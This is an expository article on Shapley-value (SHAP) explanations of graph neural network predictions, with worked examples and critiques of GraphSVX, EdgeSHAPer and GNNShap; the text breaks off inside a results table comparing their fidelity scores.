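# Shapley-value (SHAP) explanations of graph neural network predictions

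## Graph neural networks, Shapley values and SHAP

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. So can a collection of scientific papers, with papers as nodes and citations as edges. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input, usually with a list of numbers (the features) attached to each node, and predicts something about it, such as whether a molecule is likely to cause mutations or which field a paper belongs to. The output doesn't show which atoms or citations the prediction depended on.

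SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives such an account for one prediction at a time. It treats the parts of the input as players in a cooperative game and the prediction as their joint payoff, which it divides among them by a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method and gave a practical way to estimate each part's share. For a model that predicts house prices from a table, the parts are columns such as size, location and age. On a graph, it is less obvious what the parts are and what it means to leave one out, and the graph methods differ mostly in how they make those two decisions.

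### How a GNN computes a prediction

GNNs work by message passing. Each node holds a set of numbers, its representation, which each layer of the network updates in three steps. The layer computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current representations, combines the messages arriving at each node, for instance by adding them, and computes the node's new representation from the combined message and the old representation. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes these steps in general form. Training sets the weights used in the steps, and the weights stay fixed when the network's predictions are explained afterwards.

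Take three nodes in a row, a-b-c, with one feature each: 1 at a, -0.5 at b and 1 at c. Let the message be simply the neighbour's number, let the node add up its messages, and let the update be the node's own number plus that sum. After one layer a holds 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, c holds 0.5 as well, and b holds -0.5 + 1 + 1 = 1.5. (A real layer would also multiply by learned weights and apply a nonlinear function.)

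At this point the number at a depends on b's feature but not on c's. A second layer would make it depend on c's feature too, because b's number now includes that feature and b would pass it on to a. After L layers, a node's representation depends only on the nodes within L steps of it, which make up its receptive field.

In node-level prediction, such as predicting the field of one paper, the network computes its answer from the target node's final representation, so nothing outside the target's receptive field affects the answer. In graph-level prediction, such as classifying a whole molecule, an additional readout stage pools the representations of all the nodes into one, typically by a sum or an average, and an output layer turns the pooled representation into a prediction. Suppose the readout for a-b-c is a sum, and the output layer multiplies that sum by 0.8, subtracts 1 and replaces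 any negative result with 0. The pooled sum is 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the prediction is 0.8 × 2.5 - 1 = 1.

### The Shapley value

An obvious way to measure how much each node contributes to the output of 1 is to remove one node at a time and record how far the output falls. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes this method for edges and calls it occlusion. In a-b-c, deleting either a or c lowers the output from 1 to 0, and deleting b lowers it to 0.6. The drops of 1, 1 and 0.4 add up to 2.4, which is more than the prediction of 1. Nodes a and c are of no use without each other, so the method credits each with what they do jointly. Such dependence is common in graphs. For example, Ying and colleagues describe an edge that matters only when another path exists to complete a cycle with it.

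The Shapley value deals with this by using every combination of players. A coalition is a set of players treated as present, with the rest absent, and the value function, v, assigns each coalition a number. Here the players are the three nodes, and v is the network's output with the absent nodes and their edges deleted.

| Nodes present | Pooled sum | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 |
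| b | -0.5 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 | 0 |
| b, c | 1 | 0 |
| a, c | 2 | 0.6 |
| a, b, c | 2.5 | 1 |

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in value when that player joins it. Node b contributes 0.4 to the coalition ac and nothing to any other. A player's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the players could join (six here).

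| Order of joining | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.433 |

Many orders put the same players ahead of i, so it is shorter to sum over coalitions and count the orders. For n players,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S) ],

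where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, explain the weight: the members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining players can arrive after i in (n - |S| - 1)! orders. With three players the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For a that gives 0/3 + 0/6 + 0.6/6 + 1/3 = 0.433.

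A Shapley value is an average, so it can hide how much a player's marginal contributions vary. Azad's lecture slides, *Scalable GNN Explanation with Shapley Values*, include a worked example with three edges as the players. One edge has marginal contributions of 0.12, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.11, and its Shapley value of 0.12 describes all four reasonably well. The 0.433 for node a, however, is an average of contributions that range from 0 to 1, and a doesn't contribute anything close to 0.433 in any order.

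The reason to use this formula is that Shapley proved it is the only way to divide the payoff that meets four axioms, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) state in their modern form in *Shapley Values*. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the value of the full coalition minus that of the empty coalition. Symmetry requires two players that make the same difference to every coalition to receive the same share, as a and c do. The dummy axiom gives zero to a player that never changes a coalition's value. Linearity applies to sums of games, so if someone averages the outputs of two networks, each node's score for the average is the average of its two scores. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different list of axioms. Consistency, the most useful of these, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay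 the same.

The axioms determine the division once the eight values in the table are set, but they don't constrain how those values are computed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score the parts of an input, Sarpong and Commey (2026) hold that the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, and conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. Calling the whole explanation "the unique fair division" is therefore misleading, although the phrase does describe the arithmetic correctly.

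The formula also takes a lot of computation. Each of n players is either in or out, so there are 2^n coalitions. Each player's score uses the values of all of them, in 2^(n-1) differences between a coalition without that player and the same coalition with it. Each value normally requires one run of the network, and can be reused for every player's score. Three players need only eight runs, but *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) shows a molecule of 30 atoms for which direct computation would take 2^30, or about a billion. Azad gives a figure of about four billion for explaining one prediction about a node with 32 edges in its two-step neighbourhood.

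### Two ways of estimating it

Mitchell and colleagues describe how to estimate Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of the orders in the table. For each sampled order, the network runs on the empty coalition, then again after each player is added in that order. This takes n + 1 runs and gives one marginal contribution for every player. The estimate is unbiased, and its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

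Using each order together with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single such pair gives the exact Shapley values whenever the value function contains no interaction among more than two players. An interaction is the part of the output that is due to several players together and to none of them separately. The a-b-c game fails this condition because b contributes only when a and c are both present. The pair abc and cba misses that contribution, giving 0.5 to a, 0.5 to c and 0 to b.

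KernelSHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. Suppose that the value of a coalition were just a constant plus one fixed number for each player present:

g(S) = φ(0) + the sum of φ(i) over the players i in S.

This is rarely true, but one can look for the numbers that come nearest, by least squares over all the coalitions, with each coalition's squared error multiplied by a weight. Lundberg and Lee show that with the weight

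π(S) = (n - 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n - |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. In practice this means that the fit must be perfect at those two points, so that φ(0) equals the value of the empty coalition and all the numbers together add up to the prediction. Elsewhere the weight favours very small and very large coalitions, where the effect of a single player is easiest to isolate. With ten players, a coalition of one has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014.

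In the a-b-c game, the six coalitions between the empty and the full one each have weight 1/3. Minimising the squared error, with the three scores constrained to sum to 1, again gives 0.433, 0.133 and 0.433. The resulting linear model fits badly. It predicts 0.567 for a and b together, where the network outputs 0, and 0.867 for a and c, where the network outputs 0.6. It matches the network on the empty and whole graphs but on none of the six coalitions in between. A Shapley score is a share of the full prediction, so adding up the scores of a few nodes does not predict what the network would output on those nodes alone.

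Fitting the regression to all 2^n coalitions would save no computation, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for R and Python, gives the usual method, which is to draw coalitions with probability proportional to their weight and always include the empty and the full coalition. Sampling in complementary pairs helps here too. In a test with ten players, Mayer and Wüthrich found clearly smaller errors from paired orders than from the same number of paired coalitions. But a pair of orders requires about 2n runs of the model, while a pair of coalitions requires two, and after the errors were adjusted for this difference, KernelSHAP had smaller errors.

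### What a graph leaves open

All of this applies to any model. The a-b-c graph is small enough to show what we have to decide before we can start.

The players need not be nodes. If all three nodes stay in the graph and the two edges are the players, the same network outputs 0.2 with no edges, 0.6 with either edge alone and 1 with both. Each edge therefore receives 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 is the output without edges. A chemist might instead treat b and c as a single fragment. The fragment and a then receive 0.5 each, whereas b and c received a total of 0.567 as separate players. Each of these divisions satisfies all four axioms for its own set of players. In *GNNShap*, Akkas and Azad (2024) choose edges because they consider edge-based explanations of a graph more natural and finer-grained. In *GraphSVX*, Duval and Malliaros (2021) treat the surrounding nodes and the target node's own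 features as players in one game.

Shapley values for a graph also depend on what it means for a node to be absent. For a table of features, Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, which they approximate by filling in the missing features as if they were independent of the rest. A node's features can be missing in that sense, or the node can be deleted along with its edges. The value table above assumes deletion. Muschalik and colleagues instead leave the graph as it is and replace the features of absent nodes with a baseline. If a-b-c is treated that way, with a baseline of 0, the network outputs 0.6 for a alone or c alone and 2.2 for a and c together. The prediction for the whole graph is still 1, but b's Shapley value changes from a small positive number under deletion to -0.6, and a and c have 0.8 each. This is because b still collects the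 messages from a and c when it is nominally absent, and the readout still counts them. Only b's own negative feature is removed.

It is debatable whether the 0.6 for a and c should count. With b deleted, there is no path between them, so no messages pass between them. They have a joint value only because the readout adds up their representations before the output layer applies its threshold. Counting it is defensible because the network does give that output, and the readout pools a and c in the same way when the graph is intact. But two disconnected atoms are not a molecule, and the network's training data included nothing like them. Someone who asks what a and c do together probably means a and c joined through b.

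Ying and colleagues note that an explanation of a graph-level prediction need not be connected. When it should be, as with a chemical group, they suggest extracting the largest connected piece. The Myerson value builds this requirement into the game. It scores ac as the value of a plus the value of c, which is 0 here, so b's share rises to equal the others'.

Node-level prediction has no readout to combine the disconnected parts of the graph, so a node left with no path to the target after deletion has no effect on it. Akkas and Azad use this to save computation: if a coalition contains no edge that leads into the target, they already know the output and skip running the model. Duval and Malliaros treat the same fact as a defect to repair, because a node three steps away that is alone in its coalition gets no credit for the influence it has in the full graph. They disagree about whether the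 score should belong to the distant node or to the path that carries its message.

### Quality measures and the usual comparison methods

Papers in this field tend to report the same few measures, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) collect and define in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. Fidelity+ is how much the model's output falls when the parts that an explanation ranks as important are removed, so higher is better. Fidelity- is how much it falls when only those parts remain, so lower is better. If an explanation of a-b-c picks out a and c, and parts are removed by deletion, Fidelity+ is 1 - 0 = 1 and Fidelity- is 1 - 0.6 = 0.4. A ground-truth motif is a substructure that is known to determine the label or that an experimenter has planted to do so. For example, Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes.

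Most comparisons include two methods that do not use Shapley values. GNNExplainer, from Ying and colleagues, explains one prediction at a time. It fits a weight between 0 and 1 to each edge, along with a mask over the node features, so that the network still makes the same prediction from as little of the graph as possible. PGExplainer, from Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one small neural network to predict such edge weights from the representations of the nodes at either end. It can then explain further graphs without being fitted again.

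According to *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, the most popular versions of GNNExplainer penalize both the total size of the mask and weights that are neither near 0 nor near 1. An edge weight of 0.9 therefore means roughly that the fitting procedure kept the edge. It is not a share of the output, unlike a Shapley value of 0.4, which attributes 0.4 of the output to the edge under the chosen value function.

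## Treating each node as a player

People who ask why a network assigned a paper to a certain field, or classified a molecule as dangerous, usually want to know which neighbouring papers or atoms mattered. These are nodes in the graph, so treating nodes as players gives each of them a score. It can also keep the game smaller than treating edges as players would. Cora, a citation graph used in many of these tests, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links, and each extra player doubles the number of coalitions. Nodes remain a common choice. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), for example, treats them as players and gives absent nodes average features.

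Another advantage is that node features can be players in the same game, so a reader can compare their contributions with those of nodes on a common scale. For example, a paper's predicted field may depend on both the words in its abstract and the papers around it. Duval and Malliaros designed GraphSVX to provide this common scale.

### How GraphSVX alters the graph

To explain the prediction for a target node, GraphSVX uses two lists of zeros and ones, called masks. One mask has an entry for every other node, and the other has an entry for every feature of the target. Each entry represents a player, and a 1 means the player is present. Together, the masks specify one coalition. The features of the other nodes are not separate players, so a neighbour is included with all its features or left out entirely. This keeps the method from counting the same information as both a node and a feature.

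GraphSVX removes all of an absent node's edges, so its messages reach no other node. It replaces an absent feature of the target node with that feature's average over the dataset, because a GNN cannot run with a missing value. It then runs the network on the altered graph and records the output for the class the network originally predicted.

Isolation also cuts off a distant node whenever the nodes between it and the target are absent. To reconnect them, GraphSVX restores one shortest path, chosen at random if there are several. The nodes along the path get artificial features, which are meant to let the message through without adding the nodes' own information. Duval and Malliaros describe these as average features in their main text, but their pseudocode copies the target's features.

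How absent nodes are handled can change the scores substantially, as in the a-b-c graph. Let a be the target and let the network have two layers and no readout. The output at a is twice a's feature, plus twice b's, plus c's, or 2 - 1 + 1 = 2. With only b and c as players, the output is 1 when both are absent and 1 when only b is present. Under plain isolation it is also 1 when only c is present, so b and c receive 0.5 each. If GraphSVX instead restores the path through b and gives b the average feature of the three nodes, 0.5, the output for c alone is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Node c's score rises to 2 and b's falls to -1. If b is given the target's feature instead, c scores 2.5 and b scores -1.5.

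When c joins the empty coalition with the path restored, the output rises by 3, and c is credited with the whole increase. Only 1 of it comes from c's own feature. Another 1 comes from the artificial feature on b, and the last 1 comes from a's own feature, which travels to b and back.

Duval and Malliaros found that restoring paths improved accuracy by 19% on average on two datasets, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, where the relevant nodes are often several steps from the target. It made no difference on two other datasets, where most of the relevant nodes are adjacent to the target. But the nodes of Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid have no distinguishing features, so the artificial features should match the real ones, and restoring a path brings the absent nodes on it back in full. The gain is therefore not evidence that restoring paths works on a graph like Cora, where features differ from node to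 node.

### What the theorem covers

GraphSVX fits KernelSHAP's weighted linear regression to the recorded outputs, with one coefficient for each node and one for each feature, and reports the coefficients as scores. Duval and Malliaros prove that when the regression uses every coalition, it has a single solution, whose coefficients are the Shapley values. Like Lundberg and Lee's result, this part of the argument holds for any value function, so it needs no assumptions about the network.

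Duval and Malliaros define the value of a coalition as the network's expected output given the target features that are present, with the absent nodes isolated. (They also subtract the average prediction, which is the same for every coalition.) Estimating that expectation would take many runs of the network, but GraphSVX runs it only once, with each missing feature set to its average. To equate the two, they assume that features are independent, so that the average of a missing feature does not depend on the features present, and that the model is linear, so that the output for an average input equals the average output.

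GNNs are not linear in general. In the earlier a-b-c example, the output layer maps inputs of 0 and 1 to 0, and an input of 2 to 0.6. If its input is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average output is 0.3, but the average input, 1, gives an output of 0. The derivation also omits the restored paths.

Without the assumptions, GraphSVX still computes exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition and fixes one choice of path for each. But these are the values of a game in which the network runs on GraphSVX's altered graphs. I would not read the scores as shares of an expected output, because nothing guarantees that this game is close to the one based on the expected output.

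### Reducing the number of coalitions

The dummy axiom gives every node outside the target's receptive field a score of zero, so GraphSVX can leave those nodes out without losing accuracy. GraphSVX also leaves out target features whose values are close to the dataset average, since replacing them with the average would change little.

Duval and Malliaros checked these two exclusions by putting the omitted features and nodes back in as players. The restored features accounted for 5% of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and the restored nodes for 8%. If all those nodes lay outside the receptive field, their true scores were zero and the 8% was estimation error.

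With B features and D nodes left, there are 2^(B+D) coalitions. GraphSVX reduces this to 2^B + 2^D by sampling the two masks separately. It tries combinations of features with every node absent, and combinations of nodes with every feature present. For ten features and ten nodes, the number falls from 1,048,576 to 2,048.

Separate sampling requires an extra axiom, which Duval and Malliaros call relative efficiency. The feature scores must add up to the output for the isolated target minus the average prediction, and the node scores must add up to the rest. This means averaging only over the orders in which all the features join before any node.

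That can change the scores. In the two-layer a-b-c example, let a's feature be a third player, with an average value of 0.5, and use plain isolation. The ordinary Shapley values are 0.75 for the feature, 0.25 for b and 0.5 for c. Under relative efficiency, each gets 0.5. Both sets add up to 1.5. They differ because a's feature has twice the effect when b is present to send it back, and relative efficiency credits that extra effect entirely to the nodes. When a feature and a node matter only in combination, relative efficiency gives the node all the credit, whereas the symmetry axiom would require an even split.

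The theorem therefore does not apply to the version of GraphSVX that uses separate sampling. Duval and Malliaros report that separate sampling gave identical explanations with fewer samples in their experiments. This would make sense if features and nodes interacted little in the networks they tested, but the result may not hold for other networks.

Even 2^B + 2^D coalitions are usually too many to evaluate, so GraphSVX samples a fixed number of them. It uses nine tenths of the samples for the coalitions nearest to empty and full, starting with those that have one player present or one missing, then two, and so on up to a set limit. If too few samples remain to cover every coalition of some size, it favours players that it has sampled less often. It uses the last tenth for random coalitions.

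Akkas and Azad object that this ignores many medium-sized coalitions that may be informative. The random tenth includes some, but the regression gives each of them very little weight. The objection is strongest for BA-Shapes, the graph with 80 planted houses, where the commands published with Duval and Malliaros's code set the limit at one. If the budget covers all the coalitions up to that limit, and the random ones are ignored, a player's score is the average of its marginal contributions from joining first and joining last, plus a constant that the regression adds to every player's score to make the total right. In an exact Shapley value with ten players, those two contributions make up only a fifth of the average.

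Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of four neighbours are present, and a fifth neighbour has no effect. None of the five changes the output when it joins first or last. The two-position approximation gives each of them 0.2, including the irrelevant one. The exact Shapley values are 0.25 for each of the four and 0 for the fifth.

### Results on planted motifs and molecules

Duval and Malliaros tested GraphSVX on five synthetic datasets and one real one. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and gives each different node features. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid attach six-node cycles or 3-by-3 grids to a binary tree. In BA-2motifs, the network classifies whole graphs by whether they contain a house or a five-node cycle. The real dataset, MUTAG, has 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, and the ground-truth explanations are the chemical groups NH2 and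 NO2.

They trained a three-layer GNN on each dataset. They then took as many top-ranked nodes or edges as the motif contains, and measured how accurately this selection separated the motif from the rest of the graph. Besides GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the comparison included PGM-Explainer, which gives random sets of nodes average features and fits a model of statistical dependence to the resulting outputs. Duval and Malliaros report these accuracies:

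| Dataset | GraphSVX | PGM-Explainer | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| BA-Community | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| MUTAG | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

GraphSVX comes first on every dataset except MUTAG. The margins over GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are hard to interpret, because those methods rank edges and the test scored them on edges. PGM-Explainer ranks nodes, so it is the fairest comparison, and GraphSVX beats it by 0.01 to 0.08. On the four node-level datasets, GraphSVX took 2 to 8 seconds per explanation, compared with about 7 seconds for GNNExplainer.

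Duval and Malliaros attribute the MUTAG result to the dataset and its ground truth, which they think favour methods that score edges. That can't be the whole explanation, since GNNExplainer also scores edges and did worst. The main argument for GraphSVX also doesn't apply to MUTAG, because GraphSVX scores either nodes or features, not both together, when it explains predictions about whole graphs.

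The synthetic results support Shapley values less than they appear to. When Duval and Malliaros sampled approximately every combination of nodes and features, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.80 on BA-Shapes and from 0.93 to 0.77 on Tree-Grid. This may be partly because they stopped sampling nodes and features separately. But on Tree-Cycles, the default version scored 0.83 with 500 samples, 0.95 with 1,500 and 0.88 with 3,000. More samples should bring the estimates closer to the exact Shapley values, but past some point they made the explanations worse at finding the motif. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore poor evidence that GraphSVX estimates Shapley values well. The exact values may even identify the motif less reliably than the rough estimates do.

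The sizes of the scores are more informative than their ranking. Motif nodes received 85% of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, but only 20% on BA-Community, where node features and the rest of the community also affect the label. Neither the accuracy of 0.93 on BA-Community nor GNNExplainer's edge weights could show this smaller share.

GraphSVX includes the target node in every coalition, so it never scores the target, even though the target belongs to the motif in the node-level tests. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) scores it with a continuous relative of the Shapley value. In the examples with planted houses, the target's score was close to zero and the other four nodes of the house had positive scores, so leaving the target out may lose little there. On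 a citation graph, the target's own words can matter a lot. GraphSVX covers those with its feature players, but it has no score for the target's role in relaying messages between its neighbours.

### Noisy features and noisy nodes

Cora and PubMed, another citation graph, have no known motifs, so Duval and Malliaros added information that should be useless and checked whether the explanations included it. In the first test, they gave every node 20% more features (287 on Cora and 100 on PubMed), with random values that resembled the real ones. They retrained the networks, explained 50 predictions and counted the noisy features among the top-ranked ones. GraphSVX ranked almost none of them that high, and generally fewer than GNNExplainer or ordinary SHAP did.

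The published commands run this test with a variant of GraphSVX that replaces a feature across the target's whole neighbourhood instead of only at the target. Duval and Malliaros acknowledge that this makes noisy features easier to spot, since they had added noise to every node, and that the variant works only if one gives up the node scores. On BA-Community, it found the important features with 100% accuracy, compared with 65% for the standard method. The best feature results therefore come from a version that does not score nodes and features together.

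For the second test, they added 20% more nodes (541 on Cora) with random connections and features. GraphSVX again included almost none of them in its explanations, and GNNExplainer did nearly as well.

The test assumes that the trained network ignores the noisy nodes. Duval and Malliaros checked this on a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour's message. Noisy nodes received an average weight of 0.11, almost three quarters of the 0.15 average for ordinary nodes. On PubMed, adding noisy nodes lowered the attention network's test accuracy only from 0.85 to 0.83, but lowered that of a graph convolutional network, which has no learned attention weights, from 0.88 to 0.77. If a network uses the noisy nodes, a faithful explanation should include some of them, but this test would count that as a mistake.

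## Treating each edge as a player

A node's score covers everything the node contributes, regardless of which edges carry its messages. An atom with three bonds gets one score, even if only one of those bonds carries messages that affect the prediction. Scoring edges separates these contributions, which is what Akkas and Azad mean when they call edge explanations finer-grained. Bonds are also meaningful to chemists. *Odor-Sight*, which describes a web platform for predicting odorant activity, scores bonds on the grounds that they determine a molecule's stability and reactivity.

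In a graph neural network, an edge mainly carries messages between the nodes at its ends. Its score measures how the output changes when the edge is removed and those messages stop. Because the information in the messages comes from the nodes, a high score for a carbon-nitrogen bond may mean only that the prediction depended on a nitrogen atom nearby.

### The edge game

In the edge game, every node stays in the graph and keeps its features, and a coalition is a set of edges. The value function runs the network with only those edges. With no edges, no node receives a message, but a readout still pools the nodes, so the output can be nonzero.

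In the a-b-c network used so far, each edge adds 0.4 whether or not the other is on. Suppose that a different network, on the same graph, needs both edges before either makes a difference:

| Edges on | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.6 |
| a-b | 0.6 |
| b-c | 0.6 |
| a-b, b-c | 1 |

Whichever edge joins first adds nothing, and the second adds 0.4. Each edge comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 0.2.

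The two scores add up to 0.4 rather than the prediction of 1, because the network outputs 0.6 from the nodes alone and no edge receives any of that. Edge scores can therefore be close to zero even when the prediction is confident. If a network predicts that any molecule with a bromine atom is active, however the atom is attached, all the bonds score zero. In node-level prediction, the part of the output not assigned to edges comes from the target node's own features, which GraphSVX does score. Anyone who reports edge scores should also report the network's output without edges.

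"Edge" can also mean two things. Message passing treats an undirected edge as two arcs, one in each direction, and a method can score the arcs separately or the edge as a whole. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, call these the arc unit and the bond unit. Akkas and Azad list 10,556 edges for Cora, about twice its number of citation links, which suggests that they count arcs. A chemist will usually want one score per bond, but the Shapley values of the two arcs don't always add up to the value the bond would get as a single player. The earlier example showed the same effect when merging b and c into a fragment changed their total.

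Switching an edge off is also ambiguous, because one can either delete the edge or keep it and silence its message. Both give the same result in networks that simply add up messages, like the one for a-b-c. A graph convolutional network scales each message by the number of neighbours at both ends, so deleting an edge changes the weights of the remaining messages. Di Mauro and colleagues show that silencing leaves those weights unchanged. Under deletion, an edge's score therefore includes its effect on the weights of other edges as well as the value of its own message.

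### EdgeSHAPer: one bond at a time

*EdgeSHAPer* (Mastropietro, Pasculli and colleagues, 2022) applies the edge game to drug discovery, where a network predicts whether a compound is active against a biological target. *Protocol to explain graph neural network predictions* (Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath, 2022) describes how to run the software, using the example of a four-layer graph convolutional network that predicts activity at the dopamine D2 receptor.

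EdgeSHAPer estimates each bond's score separately by Monte Carlo sampling. At each step, it draws a random arrangement of the other bonds and records the difference between the network's output with and without the bond being scored. It then averages these differences. Each arrangement is based on a random graph that includes each edge with a fixed probability. By default, this probability is the density of the molecule's own graph, which is the share of all possible atom pairs that are joined by a bond.

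For a molecule with 32 bonds, 100 steps per bond require 6,400 runs of the network. Adding the bonds one by one in 100 random orders would produce the same number of marginal contributions with 3,300 runs. The extra computation is manageable for drug-sized molecules. According to the protocol, each molecule takes 1 to 1.5 minutes on a laptop with a graphics card.

The protocol recommends 100 steps because the sum of the scores had settled by then for a test compound. A stable sum implies stable scores, because each bond has its own random draws and so the variances of the separate scores add up to the variance of the sum. But the evidence comes from one compound, and Mastropietro and colleagues warn that the scores can vary slightly with the random seed.

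I would be more careful with another of the software's checks, which lets the user limit how far the sum of the scores may deviate from the predicted probability. In the edge game just described, the exact scores add up to the prediction minus the network's output without edges. For the network in the table, that difference is 0.4, and more sampling would not bring the sum close to 1. The check makes sense only if the network's output without edges is near zero.

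EdgeSHAPer derives two small sets from the ranked bonds. The pertinent positive set contains the top-ranked bonds that are enough on their own to preserve the predicted class. The minimal top-k set contains the top-ranked bonds whose removal changes the predicted class. The software reports Fidelity- for the pertinent positive set and Fidelity+ for the minimal top-k set.

Suppose the network in the table classifies a molecule as active when its output is at least 0.8. Both edges are needed to preserve that prediction, but removing either one changes it, so the pertinent positive set has two members and the minimal top-k set has one. With a threshold of 0.5, the network would classify the molecule as active even without edges, so no edge would be needed to preserve the prediction and no removal would change it. The pertinent positive and minimal top-k sets are minimal only for the given ranking.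 When edges interact, a smaller set that skips some high-ranked edges may also preserve the prediction.

Mastropietro, Pasculli and colleagues compared EdgeSHAPer with two popular methods, one that scores nodes and one that scores edges, on predictions of compound activity. They found that EdgeSHAPer distinguished more finely between the features that determined a prediction and identified minimal pertinent positive sets. Its scores can also be negative, which shows that a bond counts against the predicted class. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* names this as the key difference from GNNExplainer, whose mask values lie between 0 and 1. But finer distinctions help only if they are correct, and for activity at a receptor there is often no ground-truth motif to check them against.

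### GNNShap: larger neighbourhoods

Citation and social graphs can have far more edges per prediction than a molecule. The 100 Cora papers whose predictions Akkas and Azad explained have 159 relevant edges on average, and one author in their graph of physics collaborations has 10,530. Their method, GNNShap, deletes edges to form the coalitions, runs the model on each coalition, and fits KernelSHAP's regression to the outputs. Most of its design is aimed at reducing the number of runs and the computation each one takes.

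GNNShap begins by discarding edges whose messages cannot reach the target by the final layer. In the two-layer a-b-c network with a as the target, no readout and each arc as a player, a message would need three layers to travel from b to c, back to b and then to a. The arc from b to c therefore cannot affect the output. Its Shapley value is zero by the dummy axiom, so GNNShap can drop it without introducing any error. On the six graphs tested, this pruning cut the average number of players by 59% (CiteSeer) to 87% (Facebook).

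Three arcs remain in the example. Without the arc from b to a, nothing reaches a and the output is 1, whether or not the other arcs are present. With only that arc, the output is 0, because b's negative feature reaches a once in each layer. Adding one of the other two arcs raises the output to 1, and adding both raises it to 2. The arcs from a to b and from c to b each have a Shapley value of 0.5, and the arc from b to a has a value of 0.

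The arc from b to a scores 0, even though every message that reaches a crosses it and deleting it from the full graph lowers the output from 2 to 1. The score is 0 because adding the arc first lowers the output by 1, while adding it last raises the output by 1. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the network doesn't use an edge.

GNNShap also skips the runs for coalitions that cut off the target, such as the four here without the arc into a. With 25,000 samples, this avoided 23% to 29% of the runs on the six graphs.

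GNNShap differs statistically from GraphSVX mainly in how it samples coalitions. GraphSVX concentrates on coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 159 players, the coalitions that include or leave out at most three players carry only about a third of the total weight in KernelSHAP's regression. Each coalition in the middle has a tiny weight, but there are so many of them that together they carry the other two thirds. GNNShap spreads its samples over all sizes. It includes every coalition of a given size if there are few enough, and otherwise draws at random. It also adds the complement of each coalition it draws. It doesn't check for duplicates, because Akkas and Azad found that checking took time and brought no clear improvement.

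GNNShap draws many coalitions in parallel on a graphics processor and runs the network on up to 1,024 altered graphs in one batch. On Cora, batching reduced the time for 100 explanations from 519 seconds to 6.7. GNNShap then solves the regression directly if there are at most 5,000 players. With more players, inverting the matrix becomes slow, so it fits the scores by iterative training.

### Results on six graphs

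Akkas and Azad tested GNNShap on three citation graphs (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), two co-author graphs, and a graph of Facebook pages joined by mutual likes. They trained a two-layer graph convolutional network on each, took the first 100 test nodes and skipped any with fewer than two edges to explain. They deleted the ten top-ranked edges for Fidelity+ and the lowest-ranked 30% for Fidelity-. Their versions of both measures use only the size of the change in the prediction, not its direction.

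The comparison includes both GraphSVX and a version of GNNShap with a sampler modelled on GraphSVX's. This version treats edges as players and uses 10,000 samples, the same number as GNNShap in this table, so comparing the two shows how much the sampler matters.

| Dataset | Fidelity+ GNNShap | Fidelity+ GraphSVX-style sampler | Fidelity+ GraphSVX | Fidelity- GNNShap | Fidelity- GraphSVX-style sampler | Fidelity- GraphSVX |
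|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.178 | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.074 |
| CiteSeer | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| PubMed | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.138 | 0.011 | 0.093 | 0.047 |
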